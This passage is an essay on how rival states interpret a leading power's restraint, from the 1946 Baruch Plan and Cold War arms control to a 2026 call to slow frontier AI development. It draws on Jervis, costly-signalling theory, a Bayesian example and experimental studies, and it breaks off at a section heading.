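# How rivals read a leading power's restraint, from nuclear weapons to AI

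## What a rival can infer when a leader holds back

States that lead in a strategic technology sometimes hold back by giving up a weapon they could build, skipping a test they could run, or proposing that every country stop together. Their rivals then have to guess why. A rival that takes the restraint at face value may hold back too, while one that suspects a trick will probably speed up. Much of the history of these guesses concerns nuclear and biological weapons, but in 2026 the same problem arose over artificial intelligence (AI).

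On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Chinese state media dismissed the idea as a "self-serving" effort to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Yet on 14 September a Chinese standards body published a safety framework that named one of Amodei's main worries, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Both sides saw the danger but disagreed about the motives of the people who proposed to slow down.

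### Four ways to explain restraint

The leader, or frontrunner, is the state that is ahead in the technology in question, or the companies based there. The rival is a competing state that watches the leader and has to interpret what it does. Restraint covers both not building, testing, deploying or using something one could, and proposing that all parties refrain. A rival can explain it in four ways:

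- Weakness: the leader cannot or dare not go on. Hitler acted in the 1930s partly on the belief that the British were weak, as the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) noted in *Hypotheses on Misperception*.
- Goodwill: the leader wants safety or cooperation more than advantage. The British gave Hitler roughly this credit when they assumed that he only wanted to settle some limited and legitimate grievances.
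- Lock-in: the leader wants to fix its advantage in place. The Global Times, a state-backed Chinese tabloid, took Amodei's essay for a "Cold War playbook" against China, as The Straits Times reported in *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).
- Deception: the leader has not really stopped. A rival that hears of a halted AI training run may suppose that the run has moved to another building.

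The examples from the 1930s do not concern a technology, but they involve the same guesswork. People often combine these readings. The Chinese experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a Global Times article (Qi, 2026), saw the American debate both as an attempt to contain China and as a sign of anxiety that China was catching up.

### The security dilemma

A peaceful state often struggles to dispel suspicion because much of what it does to protect itself makes other states less safe. Jervis (1978) explained this problem, known as the security dilemma, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut any country off from its trade and colonies. British ministers thought their own fleet harmless to Germany and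 the German fleet a mortal threat. In Jervis's view, they were right about the German fleet, which was built against Britain, but wrong about their own, because the Germans knew that the Royal Navy could threaten their trade and colonies in any quarrel.

Mutual restraint looks like the way out, but a state that joins in may find that its partner has cheated. Jervis thought that this fear of exploitation drives the dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe on its island and could wait for an aggressor to reveal its intentions before responding. Austria could not, because it was surrounded by strong powers. A rival that trails in a fast-moving technology probably feels closer to Austria's position than to Britain's.

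The leader tends to think that its intentions are plain. At the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that felt the treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Jervis used the exchange to show how a state that assumes everyone knows it is peaceful can conclude that whoever objects to its arms must be planning something. A leader sure of its good faith can dismiss a complaint about lock-in the same way.

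Giving a rival the benefit of the doubt can also be a mistake. The British in the 1930s were, if anything, too alert to the security dilemma. They believed that misunderstanding had helped cause the First World War, so they treated an aggressor as an insecure defender of the status quo.

### Whose cost makes a signal credible

A leader with bad intentions can make the same speeches as one with good intentions. Rivals therefore look for costly signals, which are acts that give evidence of a state's intentions because a state with different intentions would lose too much by taking them. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) specifies that the loss need only fall on a hypothetical dishonest sender, so an honest sender may lose nothing by the same act.

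Governments have two standard ways to create such a cost. A government ties its hands when it sets up a penalty for changing course later, for example by making a public promise that voters will punish it for breaking. An honest government expects no penalty, because it means to keep the promise. A government sinks costs when it spends money up front that it can't recover whatever happens afterwards, for example on fortifications around a disputed territory. Honest and dishonest governments both bear this expense.

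Yoder argues that a government can usually find a way to commit itself to a threat, but usually not to a reassurance that it has no plan to harm or dominate a rival. Voters seldom punish a leader for going back on a concession to an adversary. A government that wants to reassure a rival therefore has to rely mostly on military restraint, such as cutting forces, passing up easy expansion, signing arms control agreements, or buying only defensive weapons even where offensive ones work better. Each of these can leave a well-meaning state more vulnerable to third parties, if not to the rival itself. Well-meaning states therefore hesitate to go far, and a state with worse intentions can pass for one of them by making the same small gestures.

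Yoder argues that an arms control agreement is a credible signal of peaceful aims only if it favours the other side. Otherwise a state with hostile aims would sign it too, for the relative gain. When the leading country proposes that everyone stop where they are, the proposal fails this test almost by definition because it preserves that country's lead, however sincere the people behind it are.

Restraint can also reflect a state's circumstances rather than its goals. A state under enough pressure will cooperate whatever it wants in the long run. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which worked within American-led institutions and showed little sign of wanting to overturn them. American observers could not tell China's aims from this, because a hostile China would have done the same to avoid containment while it grew. Their suspicion was similar to the one Chinese newspapers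 voiced in 2026. Yoder's argument is about rising powers, but a leading power can also come under pressure from its budget, its voters or a technical failure.

Motives are also hard to infer because one act can serve several purposes. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes an editorial in China Daily, another state-owned newspaper, which claimed that the American executives wanted to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. The executives could have all three motives and still be sincerely concerned about safety.

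### Old images and new evidence

Rivals already have an opinion of the leader when they interpret a new gesture. *Hypotheses on Misperception* argues that decision-makers fit incoming information to the images they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and they feel sure of their view. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, faced this problem after his victory over France in 1871. He now mainly wanted to keep things as they were, but for at least ten years most European statesmen thought he was planning further aggression. His manoeuvres to keep the peace looked a lot like those he had used earlier to prepare for war.

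Jervis warned against calling this a bias too quickly. The psychologist Charles Osgood had thought it illogical of Westerners to distrust a proposal because the Soviets praised it. Jervis replied that the distrust was logical for someone who believed the Soviets were aggressive. (Psychologists now speak of reactive devaluation when people value a proposal less because an adversary made it.) Neither physicists nor foreign ministers can revise a well-supported theory every time a fact conflicts with it. Jervis also thought that those who feared a spiral of mutual suspicion and those who wanted to deter the Soviet Union disagreed about Soviet intentions, rather than about how states behave in general.

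His most uncomfortable example is Winston Churchill, who happened to be right about the Nazis. Churchill fitted each Nazi action to what he already believed, much as Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain did, without considering with an open mind whether the appeasers might explain it better.

A misperception is a reading that does not match the leader's actual reasons, regardless of how the rival reached it. Sensible reasoning can therefore produce a misperception, and prejudice can produce a correct suspicion.

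The Chinese suspicion of September 2026 had some basis. Amodei's essay asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment to China, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also argued that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Chinese readers could correctly infer that Amodei wanted the American lead to last. But the passages on chips do not settle whether the talk of safety was only a cover for this wish, because someone who sincerely feared both runaway AI and Chinese dominance would have written them too.

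Jervis hypothesized that people overlook that evidence which fits their theory may fit other theories equally well. For example, in 1940 the British and the Norwegians detected German ships on their way to invade Norway. Both expected the Germans to try to break out into the Atlantic, and the ships' course was at first consistent with either a breakout or an invasion.

Similarly, the experts in the Global Times article treated the call to slow down and the insistence that there be no moratorium as two forms of the same effort to contain China. Their view was consistent, since different Americans held the two positions and both camps talked about staying ahead of China. But if both positions count as containment, an observer cannot use either one to judge whether containment is the aim.

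Some of the errors run in a consistent direction. Jervis judged that statesmen more often see hostility where there is none than miss it where it exists, and that they overestimate how coordinated other governments are. He did not think they should always correct for their tendency to see hostility. A government may reasonably decide that an unnecessary arms race would harm it less than misplaced trust.

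### Three possible leaders

Bayes' rule makes it possible to say how far a given act of restraint ought to change a rival's mind. A review of Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* in The Cove, a website of the Australian Army, describes Bayesian reasoning as the optimal way to combine new information with prior beliefs. For a rival that is trying to work out what type of leader it faces, the rule is:

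P(type | act) = P(type) × P(act | type) ÷ P(act)

P(type) is the prior, the probability the rival gives to a type of leader before seeing the act. P(act | type) is the likelihood, the chance that a leader of that type would act this way. P(act) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all types. P(type | act) is the posterior, the probability the rival should give to that type after seeing the act.

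Suppose a leader can be one of three types. The first seeks safety, the second seeks advantage, and the third has no choice but to stop. The rival starts by giving them probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. These and all later numbers are illustrative, not measured.

Now the leader proposes a freeze that binds everyone. A leader that seeks safety would very likely do this (0.9). So would a leader that has to stop anyway, since it would want others to stop too (0.9). A leader that seeks advantage would be nearly as likely to propose it, because the freeze would keep it in front (0.8). Multiplying priors by likelihoods gives 0.27 for safety, 0.40 for advantage and 0.18 for having to stop, which add up to 0.85. Dividing each by 0.85 gives posteriors of about 0.32, 0.47 and 0.21. The rival has learned almost nothing, and its best guess is still that the leader seeks advantage.

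Suppose instead that the leader stops alone. A leader seeking advantage would hardly ever do that (probability 0.02). A leader seeking safety might (0.3), though it would hesitate because a less careful competitor could take its place. A leader with no choice is the most likely to stop (0.6). The posteriors are now about 0.41 for safety, 0.05 for lock-in and 0.55 for weakness, so lock-in has become much less likely and weakness is now the most likely reading.

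The probabilities change again if the rival can see that the leader could have continued. A leader with no choice would rarely appear able to continue, so the likelihood for that explanation falls to 0.1, while the likelihoods for the other two stay the same. This raises the probability of goodwill to 0.75.

| What the rival observes | Seeks safety (goodwill) | Seeks advantage (lock-in) | Has no choice (weakness) |
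|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Proposal of a freeze that binds everyone | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Leader stops alone | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Leader stops alone and could visibly have continued | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

(Rounding makes the third row add up to slightly more than one.)

Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. A leader that seeks safety is barely more likely than one that seeks advantage to propose the freeze (0.9 against 0.8), but fifteen times as likely to stop alone (0.3 against 0.02). These numbers illustrate Yoder's point about dishonest senders.

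The calculation also assumes that the rival can tell whether the leader has stopped. If the rival has only an announcement to go on, a leader that seeks advantage can announce a halt and continue in secret. If the chance of that is 0.4 instead of 0.02 and the rest of the last case is unchanged, the probability of goodwill falls from 0.75 to 0.29 and the probability that the leader seeks advantage rises to 0.65. The rival's inability to check is enough to produce the deception reading.

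A rival's conclusion also depends on its priors. Suppose a more hostile rival starts with probabilities of 0.05 for safety, 0.75 for advantage and 0.2 for no choice. After seeing the most convincing act in the table, it ends up at 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. The probability it gives to safety has risen sixfold, but it now thinks the leader most likely had no choice. Two rivals can therefore reason correctly about the same act and still disagree about what it means. A rival that starts with a probability of zero for safety will stay at zero whatever the leader does.

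The rival should also be slow to condemn a leader that does not stop. With the same likelihoods for stopping alone, that decision lowers the original rival's belief in the leader's goodwill only from 0.30 to 0.27, because most leaders that care about safety would not stop alone either.

The model is crude, most obviously because it treats safety and advantage as the aims of different leaders, when Amodei, for one, openly wanted both. But it does show the leader's dilemma. The rival learns little if the leader gives up only a little, because a leader bent on advantage would do the same, but it may suspect that a larger sacrifice was forced. The leader's best answer is to show the rival that it could have continued, which may mean keeping the laboratories, staff and stockpiles it would have needed. The rival then has to verify that nobody is using them.

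## Experiments on how people read an adversary's concessions

The Bayes example assumed how often each type of leader would make a given gesture. The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out these frequencies from what each type stands to gain or lose. In a model he published in 2000 and developed in 2005, two well-meaning states can always convince each other that they mean well, however suspicious they are at first, if they start with a gesture of the right size. Other researchers later tested the model on students, or asked members of the public and a smaller number of officials how they would interpret an adversary's concessions. On the whole, people were harder to reassure than Kydd's model predicts.

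### The right size for a first gesture

In Kydd's model, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, which could mean limiting their arms or building them up. Each player is either benign or hostile, and knows its own type but not the other's. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give these payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to a benign player | Payoff to a hostile player |
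|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

Both types lose the same amount if they cooperate and the other player exploits them. But if the other player cooperates, a benign player prefers to cooperate too, while a hostile player prefers to exploit that cooperation.

Suppose they play only once. A hostile player defects, because it does better that way whatever the other player does. A benign player's choice depends on its trust, t, the probability that the other player is also benign and will cooperate. If it cooperates, it gets 2 with probability t and −1 with probability 1 − t, which averages 3t − 1. If it defects, it gets 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise, which averages t. Cooperating is worth the risk only if 3t − 1 is at least t, so trust has to be at least 0.5.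 Below that, two benign players will defect against each other even though both would prefer mutual cooperation.

Kydd's solution is to add a round before the main one. Its payoffs are those in the table multiplied by a weight, a, and each player sees what the other did before the second round starts. An agreement to announce missile tests might have a very low weight, while scrapping half an arsenal might have a high one. Players learn who is benign if benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile players do not, but this can fail in two ways.

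One danger is that a hostile player pretends to be benign. If it defects immediately, it gets 2at on average in the first round and nothing in the second, because the other player now knows it is hostile. If it pretends, it gets a(2t − 1) in the first round, which is a loss when trust is below 0.5. But it can then exploit a benign partner in the second round, which is worth 2t on average. Pretending is no better than defecting immediately if a is at least 2t, so the stakes in the first round must not be trivial.

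The other danger is that a benign player is too afraid to cooperate. If it does cooperate, it gets a(3t − 1) in the first round and 2t in the second. If it defects, it gets at in the first round and nothing afterwards, because its partner takes it for a hostile player. Cooperating pays only if a is no more than 2t/(1 − 2t), so the first round must not be too important either. For any trust below 0.5, the two conditions together are:

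2t ≤ a ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

If trust is 0.2, the weight of the first round must be between 0.40 and 0.67. The next table shows what a player with this level of trust can expect over both rounds if everyone else behaves as Kydd hopes.

| Weight of the first round | Benign player cooperates | Benign player defects | Hostile player pretends | Hostile player defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
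| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

At a weight of 0.2, a hostile player does better by pretending to be benign, so a friendly first move is weak evidence that a player is benign. At a weight of 1, even a benign player prefers to defect. The two types behave differently only at a weight of 0.5.

The predictions that Yoder and Haynes derive from the model agree with this formula. For trust of one third, the formula gives a range from 0.67 to 2, and they expect the types to separate at weights of 0.8 and 1 but not at 0.6 or below. (At exactly 2, a benign player has nothing to gain or lose by cooperating, and they predict that it will defect.)

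The range never disappears as long as there is some trust, which is why Kydd could say that initial suspicion need not prevent cooperation. But it narrows quickly as trust falls, and at a trust of 0.1 it runs only from 0.20 to 0.25. Both players in the model know how much they trust each other, whereas a government can only guess how much its rival trusts it. If the rival is very suspicious, a small error in that guess makes the gesture either too small to prove anything or too dangerous to offer.

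### A test with students

Kydd's result challenges offensive realism, a school of thought in international relations. Offensive realists hold that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and so must assume the worst. In their view, a gesture that sacrifices enough to be believable will nearly always be too risky for a benign state to make. Kydd showed that rational players need not behave as offensive realists expect, but real people still might.

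Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play the game for money at Purdue University. In each of 18 sessions, participants played 24 to 43 games, each with a random partner. A computer assigned each player a type and showed both players the probability that the other was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The weight of the first round was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. After the first round, the players guessed each other's type, said how confident they were, and earned 50 cents for a correct guess. The second round paid up to a dollar.

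These conditions were chosen to favour cooperation, because a theory that fails an easy test is unlikely to pass a hard one. Under the model, benign players should have cooperated in the first round in 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and weight, and pairs of benign players should always have cooperated in the second round in 14 of the 18.

The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd predicted. As the stakes of the first round rose, hostile players soon stopped cooperating, while benign players kept cooperating at higher stakes. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the first round had a weight of 0.2, but nearly 85% when it had a weight of 2. Participants' trust also rose more after a gesture that risked more. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first round had intermediate stakes.

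Benign pairs cooperated in the second round much less often than the model predicts. Averaged across all levels of trust, the rate peaked at just over 40%, at a weight of 0.6. Even with high initial trust, it never rose above 54%. With low initial trust, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time at weights from 0.4 to 1, although the model puts the most informative gestures in that range.

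Some participants gave up money by defecting in the first round. When a rational benign player should have cooperated in that round, participants defected 43.4% of the time. With high trust and a weight of 0.6, for example, cooperating was worth 91 cents on average, compared with 65 cents for defecting.

Dislike of risk could explain part of this, but the defectors also misjudged their partners. When they saw the other player cooperate, their trust rose by 0.189 on average, compared with 0.254 among those who had cooperated themselves. They guessed the other player's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators. Experience did not help, as participants played much the same way at the end of a session as at the beginning.

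Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a disposition only some people have, rather than something international politics forces on everyone. If they are right, it matters a great deal who in the rival's government interprets the gesture. A few habitual pessimists can also make cooperation riskier for everyone else, because a well-meaning player can no longer count on a well-meaning partner to respond.

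The game leaves out much of what makes restraint hard to interpret. The players knew the exact payoffs, knew for certain whether the other had cooperated, and had no history with each other. A rival watching a real leading power has none of these advantages, so the laboratory rates may well be optimistic.

### Who makes the proposal

In Kydd's game, everyone knows how much a gesture is worth. In practice, a rival has to work out whom an arms control proposal would favour, and people judge the same terms differently depending on who proposed them.

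The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger discussed the best-known experiment in *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (1991). During the Cold War, researchers described a plan for drastic nuclear cuts by both superpowers to pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area. They told some that the plan came from President Ronald Reagan, others that it came from unnamed policy analysts, and the rest that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Of those who thought the plan was Reagan's, 90% said that it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly, compared with 80% of those who thought it was the analysts' and 44% of those who thought it was Gorbachev's.

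Ifat Maoz and colleagues found the same tendency among Israeli Jews in *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002). They showed participants a peace plan that the Israeli government had written. Those who believed it came from the Palestinians liked it less than those who knew it was their own government's.

Of these experiments, the California one comes closest to testing the lock-in reading, because it asked people whom the terms would benefit. Most of the others asked how threatening or credible the adversary seemed. Among the analysts, the plan lost only 10 points when it was attributed to a neutral source instead of Reagan, but another 36 when it was attributed to Gorbachev. This suggests that a leader who wants a rival to consider a freeze on its merits might do better to have it proposed by someone the rival accepts as neutral.

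It is less clear whether the pedestrians were being unreasonable. Jervis's defence of Westerners who distrusted whatever the Soviets praised applies to them too. Few people on a California street could calculate how the cuts would affect the nuclear balance, but the pedestrians could reasonably suppose that Gorbachev had done so and would not have offered a plan that hurt his country. The author's identity was therefore evidence about the terms, and the experiment cannot separate sensible use of that evidence from simple dislike of the author. A proper test would use experts who can evaluate the terms for themselves.

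Discussion among government officials may not prevent such mistakes. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran three large group experiments for *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*. They found that groups were just as prone as individuals to reactive devaluation and to two other biases that favour hawkish choices. Putting one person in charge of the group did not reduce the biases much, and neither did making its members more diverse.

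### Costly concessions and suspicious audiences

Reactive devaluation mostly concerns proposals, which are easy to make. A concession that hurts the adversary making it should be more convincing, but here too the response depends on the audience.

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) used two survey experiments to examine how the American public responded to costly signals in the agreement. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so the signals drove Americans' views of Iran further apart.

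The paper attributes this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept information that suits one's outlook and dismiss information that does not. The pattern fits that explanation, but polarization alone does not prove bias, because the two rivals in the Bayes example also ended up further apart after reasoning correctly about the same act. Motivated scepticism would be easier to identify if suspicious people also judged the same concession to be a smaller sacrifice or easier to fake than trusting people did. In either case, a leading power's concession has a similar effect on a rival it wants to reassure. It strengthens the views of those in the rival's capital who were already inclined to trust the leading power, but may hardly change the hawks' views.

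*Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022) found a second kind of asymmetry, between friendly and hostile acts, in a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans. When another country mobilized a small part of its army, people took this as credible evidence of aggression, but they did not see it as conciliatory when the country withdrew even a large part. Kim calls this a negativity bias.

The respondents also had some reason to give mobilization more weight than withdrawal. A state that plans to attack may pull troops back for a while, since it can send them forward again, but a state with peaceful aims has less reason to mobilize. If so, mobilization distinguishes the two types better than withdrawal does. Giving almost no weight to a very large withdrawal is harder to defend, because troops that have left can't attack until they return, and the other side would probably see them coming.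 The result also suggests that a leader cannot expect an act of restraint to cancel an act of aggression of the same size.

### Power and a record of restraint

When a leading power asks a rival to stop, it also implicitly promises not to take advantage of the rival afterwards. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about threats. If someone says "one more step and I shoot," the other person has no reason to obey unless they believe they won't be shot if they stand still.

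Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes a state's threats more believable and its promises of restraint less so. They use this to explain why the United States so often fails to coerce much weaker countries. They cite the political scientist Thomas Christensen, according to whom Mao Zedong became convinced that the United States was aggressive when its forces crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea in October 1950, and dismissed its later promises of restraint. Saddam Hussein likewise had little reason to comply with American demands in 2002 and 2003 if he thought Washington would try to overthrow him anyway.

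Their Libyan case began more hopefully. Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly asked for assurances that the United States would not seek to remove him, and he dismantled his nuclear programme after receiving them. In 2011 the United States joined the military intervention against his regime. Cebul and colleagues note that this arguably broke the earlier promise, and other governments can take it into account when deciding whether to give up a weapon in exchange for an American assurance.

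In one experiment, researchers asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to read about a hypothetical confrontation with China, varying how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint in the past. Participants were more willing to accept China's demands when both its threats and its assurances were credible. Greater power made China's threats more credible but its assurances less so. A reputation for restraint made its assurances more credible.

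This result is particularly relevant to a leading power because the strength that allows it to offer restraint also makes its rival doubt that the restraint will last. The rival would find the same promise easier to accept from a weaker state. A good record can partly offset this doubt, but the leader has to build that record by choosing not to ask for more after others have already given way. A country that has only recently taken the lead in a new technology will have had few chances to do this, so its rival will probably judge it by what it did in other fields.

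The experiment concerns demands backed by threats, but a proposal for mutual restraint need not involve a threat. The two are most alike when the leader combines the proposal with sanctions or other pressure, because the rival then has to judge whether agreeing would end the pressure or lead to another demand.

### Which Chinese signals reassure Americans

In *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) compared several kinds of reassurance by surveying 1,931 members of the American public and 1,270 foreign policy experts. The experts included about 790 academics, 230 think tank researchers and 250 people who had held fairly senior posts under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump. Lin and Ralston carried out the surveys in December 2022, more than three years before the article appeared.

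The experiment concerned the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad. All participants read that the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, had told a press conference that concerns about the programme in Africa were overstated. One group read only this, while each of the other groups also read one of three justifications. The researchers then compared how threatening the groups found the programme on a scale from 0 to 6.

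| Justification | Main effects on perceived threat |
|---|---|
| China is waiving and restructuring African debt (costly signal) | About 0.50 lower among think tank researchers |
| Africa and the United States can both gain from the programme (mutual gains) | About 0.53 lower among Republican experts, security experts and East Asia experts |
| China is only doing what the United States does and deserves equal treatment (fairness) | About 0.23 higher among policymakers and the public |

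The success of the mutual gains argument is surprising under signalling theory, because it costs nothing to claim that everyone will benefit, and a hostile China would claim the same. Debt relief costs money, yet it clearly reassured only one of the groups. This may be because respondents only read a short report of what Wang had said and could not check whether China had forgiven any debt. Debt relief may therefore have seemed to them like more talk.

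The appeal to fairness backfired. Lin and Ralston suggest that a demand for equal treatment sounds threatening to people who do not regard the other side as an equal. In negotiations over mutual restraint, a rival that calls a freeze unfair to the country behind may therefore confirm the leader's suspicion that the rival wants to overtake it.

None of the three justifications seemed to reassure the policymakers as a group. The policymakers also started out more worried than the academics, think tank researchers and public, by 0.82 to 1.07 points, which is more than the effect of any of the signals. But if the researchers divided the small policymaker sample equally between the four versions, only about 64 people read each one, too few to measure a change of a quarter of a point reliably. A modest reassuring effect on policymakers could therefore have gone unnoticed, and the backlash against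 the fairness argument is more certain among the public than among policymakers.

The researchers also compared many groups and several signals, so one or two of the differences may be due to chance. The clearest result is probably that experts react differently from one another. Democrats, for instance, saw less of a threat than Republicans in every sample, and the gap was widest among the policymakers, at 1.05 points.

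### From survey respondents to officials

Most participants in these experiments were American students or members of the American public, and none was responsible for a country's safety. Whether their reactions are any guide to how officials react is partly an empirical question, and there is some evidence on it.

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer gathered 162 pairs of results from experiments that gave political elites and the public the same treatment. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Many of the gaps in their political attitudes come from who the elites are rather than from special expertise. This is compatible with Lin and Ralston's finding that policymakers saw more of a threat, because officials may start from a different view of the adversary and still respond to new evidence much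 as other people do.

In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a similar study, surveying members of the Knesset, the Israeli parliament. Costly signals influenced the politicians' judgements, as they did the public's. How much politicians believed the signals depended more on their general outlook on foreign policy than on their military or political experience. The study tested signals of resolve, or willingness to stand firm, so it does not show that politicians would find a costly concession equally persuasive.

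Officials also tend to decide in groups, which may make them slower to change their minds. In another large experiment, Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues (2025), in *Diplomacy by Committee*, found that groups initially judged an adversary to be more resolved than individuals did, and then revised their opinion less when they received new information. A leader's first announcement may therefore matter more than later clarifications.

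Yoder and Haynes argue that if officials are more rational than the undergraduates in their study, they should follow Kydd's model more closely, so the finding that gestures are more convincing when the sender gives up more should also hold for officials. They are less certain that the low rates of cooperation would carry over, since better reasoners might cooperate more. The surveys, likewise, are good evidence that the source of a proposal, the sender's power and the reader's outlook all affect how a proposal is read, but poor evidence of how large these effects would be in a cabinet meeting.

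Another difficulty is that most of these studies asked Americans to interpret the actions of China, Iran or the Soviet Union, whereas in AI it is largely the Chinese who have to interpret American restraint. The main exception is a survey experiment that Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran in both China and the United States. They found signs of the security dilemma in both countries, especially among the Chinese respondents. Considering the situation from the other country's point of view changed the policies that people preferred, but often towards escalation rather than cooperation. Someone who imagines a rival's point of view may well conclude that the rival is afraid and about to act.

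The study's respondents were members of the public, and Chinese officials may have better information and different incentives. The study also dealt with the general rivalry between the two countries, not AI. None of the experiments discussed here asked Chinese readers to interpret a pause in AI development. A researcher could do this by showing Chinese AI scientists or policy advisers the same proposal attributed to different sources, such as an American company, a group of neutral scientists and a Chinese institute. The researcher could also vary whether the proposal binds only the leader or everyone, and whether it lifts American export controls on chips. Asking respondents to choose between weakness, goodwill, lock-in and deception as explanations would show how much their suspicion depends on the terms and how much on the source.

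## American nuclear offers of 1946 and 1963, read as fixing a lead

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed putting the technology under international control. The Soviet Union saw this as a plan to preserve the American monopoly. In 1963 the Soviet Union, which by then had its own arsenal, agreed with the United States and Britain to stop most kinds of nuclear test. China, which was about a year from testing its first bomb, made much the same complaint about this agreement as Moscow had made in 1946. Declassified American records show that China was partly right.

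### The Baruch Plan

In September 1944, ten months before the first bomb test, the government's science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant predicted that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They thought only international agreements could protect the United States from the bigger bombs an arms race would produce.

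In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the control of atomic energy. A few months later J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime bomb laboratory, led a group of experts in drafting a detailed American scheme, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They did not think inspections alone would be enough, so they wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could serve a weapons programme. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would have a large head start if the agreement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in phases, but its weapons programme would keep running until the authority existed.

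Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June 1946. His speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, left the exact stages to be negotiated but made the general order clear:

1. The members agree on a charter that sets out the authority's powers.
2. As one of its first tasks, the authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and brings them under its control.
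3. The authority takes over dangerous plants and inspects or licenses the rest. The United States gives up control of its own nuclear activities as each stage requires.
4. Once the controls and penalties are working, the United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has.

Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources before the United States gave up a single bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have abandoned the process partway through and lost little. Baruch also made American compliance depend on the control system becoming "fully effective", without saying who would judge this.

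In public the two sides argued more about a different veto. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five great powers could block the punishment of a country that broke the rules. Baruch wanted to remove this right in nuclear cases and promised violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". The Soviet Union had few friends on the commission, so it could expect the others to outvote it. But Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless. If the agreement had broken down, the only real sanction would have been a threat of war, which the United States could have made without a vote.

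Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko answered with a plan that reversed the order.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Countries set up an authority, which surveys uranium and thorium | Countries ban nuclear weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up once controls and penalties work | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
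| Supervision | The authority runs dangerous plants and inspects or licenses others | A committee under the Security Council oversees compliance |
| Punishment | Great powers cannot veto it | Each country punishes violations under its own laws, and the veto remains |
| Position if the deal collapses halfway | The United States still has bombs, and the Soviet Union has revealed its resources | The United States has no bombs, and the Soviet Union has given up little |

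Each plan protected the country that proposed it if the other side cheated. Baruch said a country needs "more than words to reassure it" before it gives up a winning weapon. The Soviet Union could have said the same about giving up its secrecy, which mattered more while it had no bomb. Neither proposal was a credible signal by Yoder's standard, because a government that wanted only an advantage could have made either one. Historians believe Moscow put forward Gromyko's plan as propaganda, without expecting the Americans to accept it, and perhaps also to learn more about the American programme.

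In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Both sides understood the abstentions as a veto.

### What the Soviet reading got right

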